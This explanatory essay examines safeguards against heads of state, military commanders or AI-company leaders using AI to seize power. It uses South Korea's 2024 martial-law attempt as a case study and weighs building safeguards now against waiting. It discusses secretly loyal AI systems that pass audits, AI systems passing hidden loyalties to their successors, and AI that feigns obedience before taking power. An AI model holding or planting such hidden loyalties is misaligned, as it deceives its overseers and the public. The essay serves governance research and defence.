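# Building safeguards in advance against catastrophic misuse of AI by leaders

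## What misuse of AI by leaders means and what holds leaders back today

Leader misuse of AI occurs when someone who already holds high office or military command, or who heads an AI company, uses AI to cause catastrophic harm or take power illegitimately. The harm may be deliberate, as when a president uses AI to hunt down the opposition, or reckless, as when a commander starts a war on a gamble. The subject overlaps with AI governance and with the much older study of coups and constitutional limits on rulers.

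Much of the vocabulary comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an AI strategy institute. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Davidson and his co-authors think the people most likely to stage one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most capable AI, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

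### The edges of the definition

Criminals and terrorists can misuse AI too, but the police and the army oppose them, whereas a head of state commands both. This matters for remedies, because a common defence against outside attackers is to tighten control at the top of an organisation, which is what a leader intent on misuse would want. A borderline case, mentioned by Forethought, is a foreign government that plants a hidden loyalty in another country's military AI. For the target this is sabotage by an outsider, but because a head of state ordered it, it also counts as leader misuse if the aim is catastrophic harm or an illegitimate seizure of power. The target can only defend itself as it would against any spy, because the institutions that could restrain the leader are in the leader's own country.

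Leader misuse also differs from misalignment, in which AI acts against everyone's orders. In leader misuse, the AI does what a leader wants. The two can overlap, since a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be obedient. Forethought's researchers think such a coup could succeed at first, before the AI systems took power for themselves. Until then it would be leader misuse, and a safeguard that stopped the leader would also have prevented the AI takeover.

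Lawful but unpopular policy falls outside the definition. Using AI to shrink the civil service, for example, may be foolish and widely hated, but voters can remove the government that does it. A harder case is one of Forethought's illustrations, in which a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they give priority to presidential directives, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign, the press protests, and the courts, under pressure, let it go ahead. This is not leader misuse, because nobody has yet seized power or caused a catastrophe, but it removes the people who might later have refused an illegal order. Safeguards, meaning rules, procedures, bodies or technical limits that make leader misuse harder, easier to detect or easier to stop, may therefore have to cover conduct that is not itself misuse.

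### The formal check and the practical check

Leaders today face both formal and practical checks. Courts can void an order, legislatures can overrule or impeach a leader, and voters can remove one in an election. In practice, leaders also need soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse an order, delay it or leak it. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on this cooperation.

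In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Davidson explains how coups get past these checks. In a military coup, officers use their troops to displace the government. In an executive coup, or self-coup, someone who already leads the government escapes the limits on the office, often over years, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. He considers mature democracies robust against military coups but noticeably less robust against executive ones.

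The practical check also has a weakness, which Davidson takes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each one tends to obey whoever he expects the others to obey. The plotter has to create that expectation, either by capturing the radio station and announcing victory, or by gathering the senior generals and telling them that everyone present has agreed, with nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would have preferred the old government, because the rest never find out that they agree with each other. It seems to follow that a refusal early in the night, where others can see it, has an effect far out of proportion to the number of people refusing.

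### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly that had filed 22 impeachment motions against officials since he took office and was cutting his budget. On the night of 3 December 2024, he declared emergency martial law on television. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* classifies the declaration as an attempted self-coup because a sitting leader used illegal means to paralyse another branch of the state. Yoon needed other people to carry out every order he gave that night.

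Umeda (2024), in *FALQs*, a guide from the Law Library of Congress, explains how South Korean law limits martial law. The president must deliberate with the cabinet before declaring it and must notify the Assembly without delay afterwards. Under Article 77 of the constitution, if a majority of all the Assembly's members ask for martial law to end, the president must comply. The Assembly has 300 members, so the request needs 151 votes, and anyone who can keep 150 members out of the chamber can block it. If the president ignores the vote, someone still has to lift martial law, because an earlier Supreme Court ruling described by The Asia Business Daily rejected the argument that it lapses automatically.

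The safeguards meant to work before a declaration of martial law had almost no effect. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, but several, including the prime minister, later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views (Kim, Associated Press, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He called nine others too late or not at all. He also went ahead without the ministers' signatures that the law requires.

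He spoke at 22:27. About 1,900 police officers then closed off the Assembly, according to a timeline from the constitutional law blog ICONnect, and some members climbed the walls to get in. At 23:25 the army chief became martial law commander, and a decree then banned the activities of the Assembly and political parties.

Meanwhile the troops were late. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, reconstructed what individual officers did. At 22:46 the special forces asked to fly helicopters through Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval they needed, refused three times because they would not say clearly what the flight was for. This delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at 23:40. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his soldiers to wait on the far side of the Seogang Bridge.

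Soldiers entered the building, some through broken windows. Yoon told the special warfare commander, Kwak Jong-keun, that the members seemed to be short of a quorum and that his men should break down the doors and drag them out. Kwak later said he had not passed the order on because it was plainly illegal, according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). Aides, party officials and Assembly staff got in the soldiers' way. One security officer, Park You-soo, held on to two soldiers as they pushed past his colleagues, according to *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026).

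At 01:02, about two and a half hours after the broadcast, 190 members voted to end martial law and none voted against. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*, 172 were from the opposition and 18 from Yoon's own party. The soldiers began to withdraw after the vote, and the cabinet lifted martial law at about 04:30.

### Which check did what

Either check alone might not have been enough. The vote gave everyone in uniform a lawful reason to stop. On Singh's account of coups, it also let all the soldiers see publicly, and at the same time, what the others were likely to do. But the vote required 151 legislators in the chamber, and the formal check had no means of getting them there. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), the Constitutional Court attributed the speed of the vote to resistance by citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by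 the military and police".

The law also influenced the soldiers. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) relays a lawmaker's view that the troops moved slowly on purpose, perhaps because they knew that the state had prosecuted participants in earlier coups. Confusion helped too, as The Diplomat (2025) describes field commanders who received only broad and vague directives.

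The officers had no explicit right to refuse. The law on military service requires soldiers to obey a superior's orders in the line of duty. In June 2026, a year and a half after the event, the defence ministry was still working on an amendment that would have soldiers first object to a suspect order and let them refuse it in certain cases, as 김 (2026) reported in *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능*.

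The practical check was only partly reliable. Seven legal officers in the counterintelligence command objected to a search of the National Election Commission's servers, yet troops still entered the commission, took the duty staff's phones and filmed the computer systems. The national police chief did not carry out the order to arrest lawmakers, but he sealed off their building. One army corps stayed in barracks on its legal director's advice, while Won notes that others sent troops. Some accounts of refusal come from the officers themselves, who gave them after the attempt had failed and when prosecutions were expected. The evidence for the airspace delay is stronger, because the times of the request and the landing support it.

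A few weeks before the armed forces balked at clearing the legislature, they carried out a reckless order that risked war. Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke a response that would justify martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeal court called the plan highly reprehensible in December 2026. The forces may have complied only because sending drones over a hostile border looks more like ordinary military business than dragging legislators out of a chamber does.

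### The courts, up to December 2026

A first motion to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December 2024, when most of his party stayed away and the Assembly had no quorum. A second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than the required two-thirds, and suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 the eight judges of the Constitutional Court removed him unanimously. They rejected his argument that he had meant the declaration only as a warning.

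In January 2025, about 200 members of the presidential security service and other guards blocked investigators who came with a warrant to arrest Yoon. Police arrested him on the second attempt, twelve days later. The guards could have refused to block the arrest, but they obeyed Yoon over the court. Yoon received a seven-year sentence for obstructing the arrest, bypassing his cabinet and falsifying the proclamation. Kim reports that the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2026, the first final ruling in any of Yoon's cases.

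On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, the most serious charge. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains the court's reasoning. The constitution lets the president declare martial law, but a president who uses it to stop the legislature from working for a substantial time is subverting the constitutional order, and the office gives no immunity. The former defence minister received 30 years and the police chief 12. The judges spared Yoon the death penalty partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and because efforts had been made to limit live ammunition and direct force. Both the restraint and the poor planning, such as going on television before cutting off the Assembly, ought to temper any confidence drawn from the case.

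Both sides appealed. The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In the drone case, the appeal court has cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23. The courts have punished the attempt heavily, though slowly. They played no part on the night itself, except to the extent that soldiers were thinking about them.

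### Three ways AI could weaken the checks

Forethought identifies three risk factors, and the events in Seoul help to show what each would change.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it is built to obey one person or a small group above the law or the institution. Forethought's military illustration begins with rising tension between two powers. Officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have their obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order. Davidson told Filan that under current American law it might be legal to program such robots to follow the president alone. Singular loyalty directly weakens the practical check on leaders,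 since a battalion of robots loyal to the president would not have stopped at the Seogang Bridge. It also weakens the formal check, because a parliament's vote or a court's warrant needs someone willing to act on it. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, since military and government systems will face close scrutiny, but it worries that leaders will push for it and that correct behaviour is hard to specify in advance.

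Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one party while appearing to serve its official users. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. The executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successor, and eventually an army buys a descendant that passes every security test. The formal check fails first, because legislators, auditors and procurement officials approve a system they would have rejected had they known about its loyalty. The practical check fails later and without warning, when officers discover that they do not control their machines. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a tenth of a force to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other systems defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, for the same reason that a tenth of a human army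 can be enough.

Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else can use. A president's inner circle might have sole use of a system that plans strategy, writes propaganda and finds gaps in the constitution, while the opposition and the courts have only much weaker tools. That mainly weakens the formal check, which relies on rivals who can foresee a manoeuvre and contest it. Executive coups tend to be long struggles, and in Venezuela the eventual winner spent time in jail first. A large advantage in planning could decide such a struggle. Exclusive access can also erode the practical check, because AI could develop new weapons without any human staff who might talk to a journalist. It can worsen the other two dangers too, since the same system could advise a head of state on which loyal machines to deploy, or help an executive hide a loyalty from inspectors.

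Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time, and that the two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to hand important work to AI. People disagree about how far AI could free a leader from needing others.

South Korea is still repairing its safeguards after Yoon's martial law declaration. On the second anniversary of the declaration, his successor, Lee Jae Myung, promised new ones, including a revision of the constitution, The Korea Times reported in *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026). With AI, the question is whether institutions should build safeguards before leaders have the capability to misuse it. One option is to build them now, because some take years to put in place and a leader who already has the capability could block them. Another is to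 rely on existing courts, legislatures and chains of command until there is better evidence of what the danger looks like, since rules written too early may address the wrong problem. A third is to draft, test and agree on safeguards now, but have them take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

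## The case for building safeguards now

People who want to build safeguards now argue mainly from timing. They think that powerful people will accept limits on their use of AI for a while yet, and that this period will end, perhaps suddenly. The argument comes down to five claims:

1. AI that can replace a coup's human supporters may arrive quickly.
2. Good safeguards take a long time to build.
3. A leader who already has the capability will not agree to limits on it.
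4. Until it is clear who will have it, even powerful people have reason to want limits.
5. A partial safeguard still helps, because many leaders try to seize power only when they see a clear opportunity.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make most of this case in their Forethought report. They conclude that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, "and so preparation needs to start today". They leave mostly implicit the claim that leaders will refuse limits, though much of the case depends on it.

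### How fast the capability could arrive

Davidson and his co-authors noted in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They think the change could be sudden because AI may take over AI research, which would speed up progress. AI's abilities in planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design might then all reach a dangerous level at about the same time. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A single project could then put more mental labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

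Building armed forces faster would also remove a warning that governments rely on today. Raising a private army takes many people and a long time, so a government notices it well before it is dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a company at the technological frontier could build an automated force from scratch very rapidly.

Events since then support part of this. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that AI can now find a huge range of vulnerabilities in important software, and hacking is one of the skills on Forethought's list. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, played a part in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in Iran. But in these reports AI assisted soldiers,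 and a coup without human supporters would need AI that could replace them.

If the capabilities arrived years apart, there would be much less reason to hurry. Suppose AI became brilliant at political strategy in 2028, but armies took another fifteen years to field robots that could replace soldiers. Legislators would see the robots coming in successive defence budgets and have time to react. Such a delay seems fairly likely for robots but much less likely for strategy and hacking, which need no factories.

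### Why safeguards take time

A safeguard's lead time is the time between deciding to create it and having it work, and some of that time is due to politics. Forethought's policy list notes that the US Congress passes fewer bills each year, although legislators can more easily add a clause to the defence and intelligence bills, which have to pass annually. Even a recent crisis does not guarantee quick action. A year and a half after soldiers broke into South Korea's parliament, the defence ministry was still working on a right to refuse unlawful orders.

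Some of the research these safeguards need is unfinished. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to follow the law, but they don't know what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about what the law is. Auditors still need better methods for finding secret loyalties. The rules also can't make AI much less useful, or companies will have a reason to resist them and a leader will have a respectable excuse to scrap them later. The three researchers say they are very unsure which rules would work best. They see this as a reason to start early, though others see it as a reason to wait.

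Safeguards that can be set up quickly tend to be easy to remove. A company can drop an internal policy as quickly as it adopted it, whereas a law is hard to pass and to repeal. The American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time. Work on durable safeguards usually has to begin earlier.

A Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Davidson describes the goal as AI systems that follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. These systems would be in use before AI progress becomes very fast.

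If legislatures responded to early abuses of AI with good rules within months, that would be the best evidence that safeguards don't need long lead times. Scandals do sometimes prompt such rules. Forethought gives the example of FISA, the 1978 American law on intelligence surveillance, which followed a Senate inquiry into abuses by the intelligence agencies. But Forethought also expects that officials designing a government AI project in a crisis will use whatever template already exists. That is a good reason to write the template now, though it doesn't show that anyone has to enact it now.

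### Why consent shrinks as the capability grows

Leaders accept limits when refusing them would leave them worse off. A president who rejects oversight of military AI today risks losing a budget vote, some senior officers and the engineers who build the systems. Forethought's policy list notes that AI researchers currently have a lot of bargaining power, citing their salaries. Once AI can do these people's work, the president will be less willing to accept oversight, both because their refusal to cooperate will matter less and because the AI being restricted will be far more useful.

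This can happen even if a leader isn't planning a coup. Forethought points out that obedient AI serves a leader's everyday interests, whatever he intends later.

Others have described parts of the same process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a dictator with obedient AI would no longer need a coalition of supporters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to taxpayers, arguing that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, predicts that people in power will probably use an AI advantage to entrench themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most extreme case, a "snap coup" in which whoever controls a superintelligent system can subvert any political or military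 authority, after which nobody would be in a position to ask for consent.

This argument rests entirely on incentives, with no data, and FISA looks like a counterexample. American presidents already had the means to wiretap people when Congress restricted them. The likely reply is that those presidents still needed money from Congress and agents to install the taps. If so, leaders become likely to refuse limits outright only once AI has replaced most of the people they depend on. Until then, their consent gets harder to obtain but remains possible, so the deadline is less sharp than the argument suggests, unless AI capability jumps. The claim would be seriously weakened if a government or company with a clear lead in AI accepted limits that outsiders could enforce, and kept to them when they worked against its interests.

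### Choosing rules before the winner is known

The philosopher John Rawls popularized the idea of choosing rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position one will hold under them. People choosing this way have reason to protect everyone, since they could end up in any position. Davidson and his co-authors apply this idea to coups. They argue that as long as nobody knows who will be able to seize power with AI, even the most powerful leaders have an interest in preventing such a seizure, and that a consensus formed now would let them keep each other in check.

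Much of the ignorance that Rawls asked people to imagine is real here. Cotra noted in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other in capability. People who study the danger also disagree about who is most likely to seize power. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state.

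Suppose that, without limits, an official has a probability *p* of ending up in control. Winning would improve the official's present position by an amount *G*, and losing would worsen it by *L*. A self-interested official should prefer limits when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *p* × *G*. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, limits are better as long as the gain is less than nine times the loss. Most officials should therefore want limits, because losing might mean prison or death, and someone already rich and powerful may have less to gain than to lose.

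For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, limits would make sense only if the loss were more than nine times the prize. At 99%, it would have to be more than ninety-nine times the prize. A fair-minded leader might set aside what he knows about his odds and choose as Rawls suggests, but safeguards are meant for leaders who won't. So if the leader who matters most is justifiably confident of winning, the argument fails for him.

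Self-interest can still lead the people around a leader to support limits on his power. Forethought points out that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. A general who helps him is therefore unlikely to share in the power, even if the leader is likely to win it. Opposition legislators have an even clearer reason to want limits. These people may be able to impose limits that the leader would never volunteer for, if they see the danger while he still needs them.

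In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and reliably doing what its controllers intend, and it is based partly on gut feeling. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. This is a problem for the veil argument, because a sitting president already knows who commands the army, while a company head can't be sure of staying ahead of rivals. It may be better to remind presidents that they can't know who will command the army after they leave office.

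Uncertainty about who will win can also make leaders less willing to accept limits. A leader who fears that a rival will win the AI race may prefer to race, or to install allies at the AI companies, rather than sign limits that the rival might ignore. Limits appeal to people who don't know who will win only if they bind everyone who might. One of the two largest routes on nonplus's list is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and no domestic safeguard in a democracy would restrain that autocracy. Forethought concedes in its policy list that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition, and it favours safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

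The veil argument would lose its practical value if one company or government pulled clearly ahead and knew it. It would lose just as much if powerful people who were still unsure of their own prospects refused limits that would burden them little and also bind their rivals.

### What a removable safeguard is worth

A leader powerful enough to refuse new limits may also be able to abolish existing ones. Davidson and his co-authors admit a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the case for acting now, because imposing limits early achieves less if leaders can easily remove them.

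Part of their answer is that some safeguards need someone else's agreement to remove. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and a company head who ends transparency takes information away from other powerful people, who may fight back. It is also harder to find a pretext for removing safeguards that barely slow anyone down. And others can see when a leader abolishes a safeguard, while a leader who never faced one can proceed without giving that signal. Separately, legal limits have a mixed record of restraining leaders.

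Forethought also argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find themselves able to. Keeping them from drifting into that position could prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could get past the safeguards. Forethought uses a fictional official, Nathan Reeves, to show its three risk factors working together, and his story fits this argument too. Reeves runs a centralised American AI project and replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He ends up surrounding the White House with robots. A rule that kept human researchers on the project might have been enough to stop him at the start.

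More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though mature democracies rarely experience them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common when people could get away with them. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he doesn't think anyone at the leading AI companies is planning a coup today. That is consistent with people there attempting one only if they saw a chance, but also with nobody there ever trying.

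Yoon's case is evidence against the hope that safeguards would deter most attempts. He declared martial law without a good plan, so the existing checks defeated him but did not deter him. If most attempts were like his, a partial safeguard could still stop some of them, but it could not be expected to deter most of them.

### Leaders who don't wait for an opportunity

Some leaders are dangerous whether or not an opportunity arises. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) want to stop such people from gaining power. They draw on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism means manipulating others for one's own ends without concern for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt, and sadism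 is pleasure in causing pain. Mild versions are common, so Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people who have at least some of the traits to an extreme degree.

Althaus and Baumann draw their historical evidence from the lives of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Stalin turned on his friends, gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered a film of the hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that he had it shown again and again. Althaus and Baumann also cite research suggesting that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

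They acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Historians probably look harder for cruelty in men who killed millions, political instability and extremist ideology may explain more than personality does, and power itself may corrupt. Their best reply is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev led the same system as Stalin and broadly shared his ideology, yet did much less harm. But the party they led had lived through Stalin and had strong reasons not to want another leader like him. In a fairer test, raters who didn't know how a leader's career ended would score the leader's character using evidence from before the rise to power. If those scores didn't predict harm, most of the argument would fail.

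AI makes malevolent traits in leaders more dangerous because these traits are associated with extreme risk-taking. Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent head of an AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs. In their worst case, a dictator uses obedient AI to rule permanently, and nobody is left to restrain his sadism.

One proposed safeguard is to screen candidates for very powerful posts, such as head of government or chief executive, with tests that a clever person can't fool. Many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin early on, but anyone who spoke up risked reprisals and sounded slanderous. A trusted test would give everyone the same evidence at the same time. The closest existing model is the top-secret security clearance, for which investigators question former spouses, colleagues and neighbours.

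The first obstacle is measuring malevolence. Candidates can lie in interviews and questionnaires, and they can charm or bribe the colleagues who vouch for them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would have to develop them using diagnosed psychopaths, many of them prisoners. The most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid both diagnosis and prison. Even a good test would make many errors. If 10 in every 1,000 candidates are malevolent, a test that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 59 people, about 50 of whom are not malevolent.

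Some also object on principle that screening would judge people on innate traits instead of their conduct. Voters might ignore the results, since experts already rate autocratic politicians higher on dark traits and many of those politicians won majorities anyway. Some critics would rather put the effort into better institutions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, clare diane, replies that the two approaches are compatible and that research on good governance has mostly neglected individuals.

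The most important objection here is that a government could abuse the test by branding its opponents as psychopaths. A leader who controlled the examiners could disqualify every rival. Screening would therefore need independent examiners and settled standards before such a leader took office. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann were still calling for the basic research, so it will probably come too late if the capability is only a few years away.

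## The case for waiting and relying on existing checks

People who would rather wait think the evidence on how leaders might misuse AI is still too thin to support good rules, and that early rules tend to target the wrong thing. They also point out that courts, elections, budgets and a free press already restrain leaders, with or without AI. Some add that worrying about future coups takes attention from present abuses. Most people who make these arguments write about AI regulation in general, so some of the arguments fit this danger better than others.

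### How thin the evidence is

No AI-enabled coup has happened. Forethought bases its case on the history of ordinary coups and on reasoning about what much more advanced AI would let a leader do, and the available probability estimates are informed guesses. Legislators have no data comparable to what drug regulators get.

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write that "no one really knows" whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule. For example, a government that punishes open dissent collects little data on what dissent looks like before it breaks out, so AI trained on that data may miss the next uprising. They also doubt that AI can replace a bureaucracy. If it can't, a leader would still need other people. In *How AI Madness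 Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter, Farrell dismisses much writing about superhuman AI as "feral thought experiments".

But uncertainty about whether AI favours authoritarians also means that nobody can rule it out. The most convincing evidence would be a successful coup, which would come too late to be useful. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence can make governments systematically neglect certain risks. They propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence.

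Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much AI would help someone trying to seize power, and research could narrow that part. The rest is about how much proof a legislature should demand before acting. More data wouldn't settle that, because two people who both put the risk at 5% could still disagree about it.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they call for stronger justification when a government restricts people because of harm it only anticipates, when the burden falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or when the government bypasses normal lawmaking. Many safeguards against misuse by leaders meet only the first condition. If Congress barred presidents from using AI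 against legislators, it would be using normal lawmaking to restrict the person who might do the harm. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, such a law needs less justification than a ban on releasing powerful AI models.

### What the call for evidence-based policy asks for

Calls for evidence-based AI policy often come with a demand for strong evidence before governments act. In July 2025, twenty researchers published a call for evidence-based policy in the journal *Science*, but they did not recommend inaction. They acknowledged that early action might be useless and that waiting might leave society exposed. Their answer was that governments should speed up the production of evidence. They asked policymakers to:

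- encourage developers to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders
- require major AI companies to tell governments, and especially the public, more about their safety practices
- monitor the harm that AI does after release
- protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test AI in good faith
- strengthen society's defences, especially where they are already inadequate, as in cybersecurity
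- help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

They also suggested that people who disagree about when evidence will appear could agree beforehand on how to respond to it. They warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent action.

These proposals only partly address misuse of AI by leaders. The twenty researchers follow an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in listing risks that already cause harm, such as scams, and others with partial evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking. Neither list includes seizure of power by leaders. Their testing and disclosure proposals are aimed at companies. A protected researcher might find a secret loyalty in a commercial model, but none of the proposals clearly obliges a president or an army to reveal how they use AI.

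### Rules that came too early and too late

In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study the governance of technology, tell this story in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* and ask whether lawmakers will make a similar mistake with AI. Something like this has already happened. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that existing regulations rest on assumptions about how developers train AI, what it produces and who supplies it, and that these assumptions don't hold for generative AI, which produces text and images.

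Bad rules can also last. The law professor Joshua Macey uses the term "zombie laws" for laws that "continue to apply after their underlying economic and legal bases dissipate". An article in The Fulcrum, an American opinion site, argues that hasty AI laws would become zombie laws. Another critic of early rules, writing in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, calls premature regulation tempting but more damaging than further study. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, borrows from finance to argue that waiting has option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Regulators who wait can still act later with better information, but they may be unable to undo a rule they have already made.

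The American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s are a good example of rules that came too early. Federal officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications. They restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a back door for the government, and opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released an encryption program. Kapoor and Narayanan present this as a warning, because encryption became the foundation of online banking and shopping. Court rulings and executive decisions undid the restrictions, most of them by 2000. Kapoor and Narayanan don't quantify the harm, but some of it outlasted the rules. Software companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their exports, and in 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

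The rules on cigarettes came too late. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress passed a law the next year requiring a mild warning label, but it didn't give a federal agency broad powers over tobacco until 2009. Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco debate of the mid-1960s as a case where demands for evidence delayed regulation and protected the industry. According to a later Surgeon General's report, smoking caused more than 20 million premature deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2014. Earlier rules would have prevented only some of those deaths, but even 1 percent is more than 200,000 people.

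Supporters of waiting can reply that the evidence on smoking was already strong in 1965, while the evidence on AI-enabled coups is weak. That's fair, and it makes tobacco a better argument against stalling once the evidence is strong than against waiting for more evidence. But Congress could still act as more evidence about tobacco came in, and it might not be able to act after a coup.

The encryption case also fits leader misuse poorly because the export rules restrained citizens and companies, and the government wanted to keep them. A rule that limits a president's use of AI has a powerful opponent from the start, so it is less likely to survive for decades, whether it is good or bad.

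Legislators can also reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* recommends regulating how people use AI and what effects it has, more than its technical details. A law against using AI to keep legislators out of their chamber would make sense however the AI worked. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject waiting altogether, comparing it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They think lawmakers can act now and correct their mistakes later, though they admit that rules tend to persist. This part of the case for waiting depends a lot on how often legislatures fix outdated technology laws.

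Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government would need to license the models companies release to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and that its powers would keep growing. A president with such powers could favour loyal AI companies and shut out the rest. So people who fear that leaders will misuse AI have good reason to be suspicious of AI safety rules that the president's office administers.

People who oppose early rules should also be able to say when they would stop opposing them. Otherwise, they could reject every actual bill as premature or badly designed and wait indefinitely. Peter Salib (2025), who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, is puzzled by writers who accept that near-future AI could kill thousands or millions of people but oppose each bill aimed at that danger. His latest example was an article by Kevin Frazier.

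### The checks that already exist

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, appealed to existing law in a dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "any lawful use", and moved to blacklist the company when it refused. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* (2026), Michael says that the United States already has robust surveillance laws and that his department obeys them. He objects to letting a company impose rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed", which he calls "not democratic".

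He has a point, because nobody elects the heads of AI companies, and they are among the people who might misuse AI. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said he was shocked to realise that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's AI. A supplier has real power over an army if it can withdraw AI that the army depends on.

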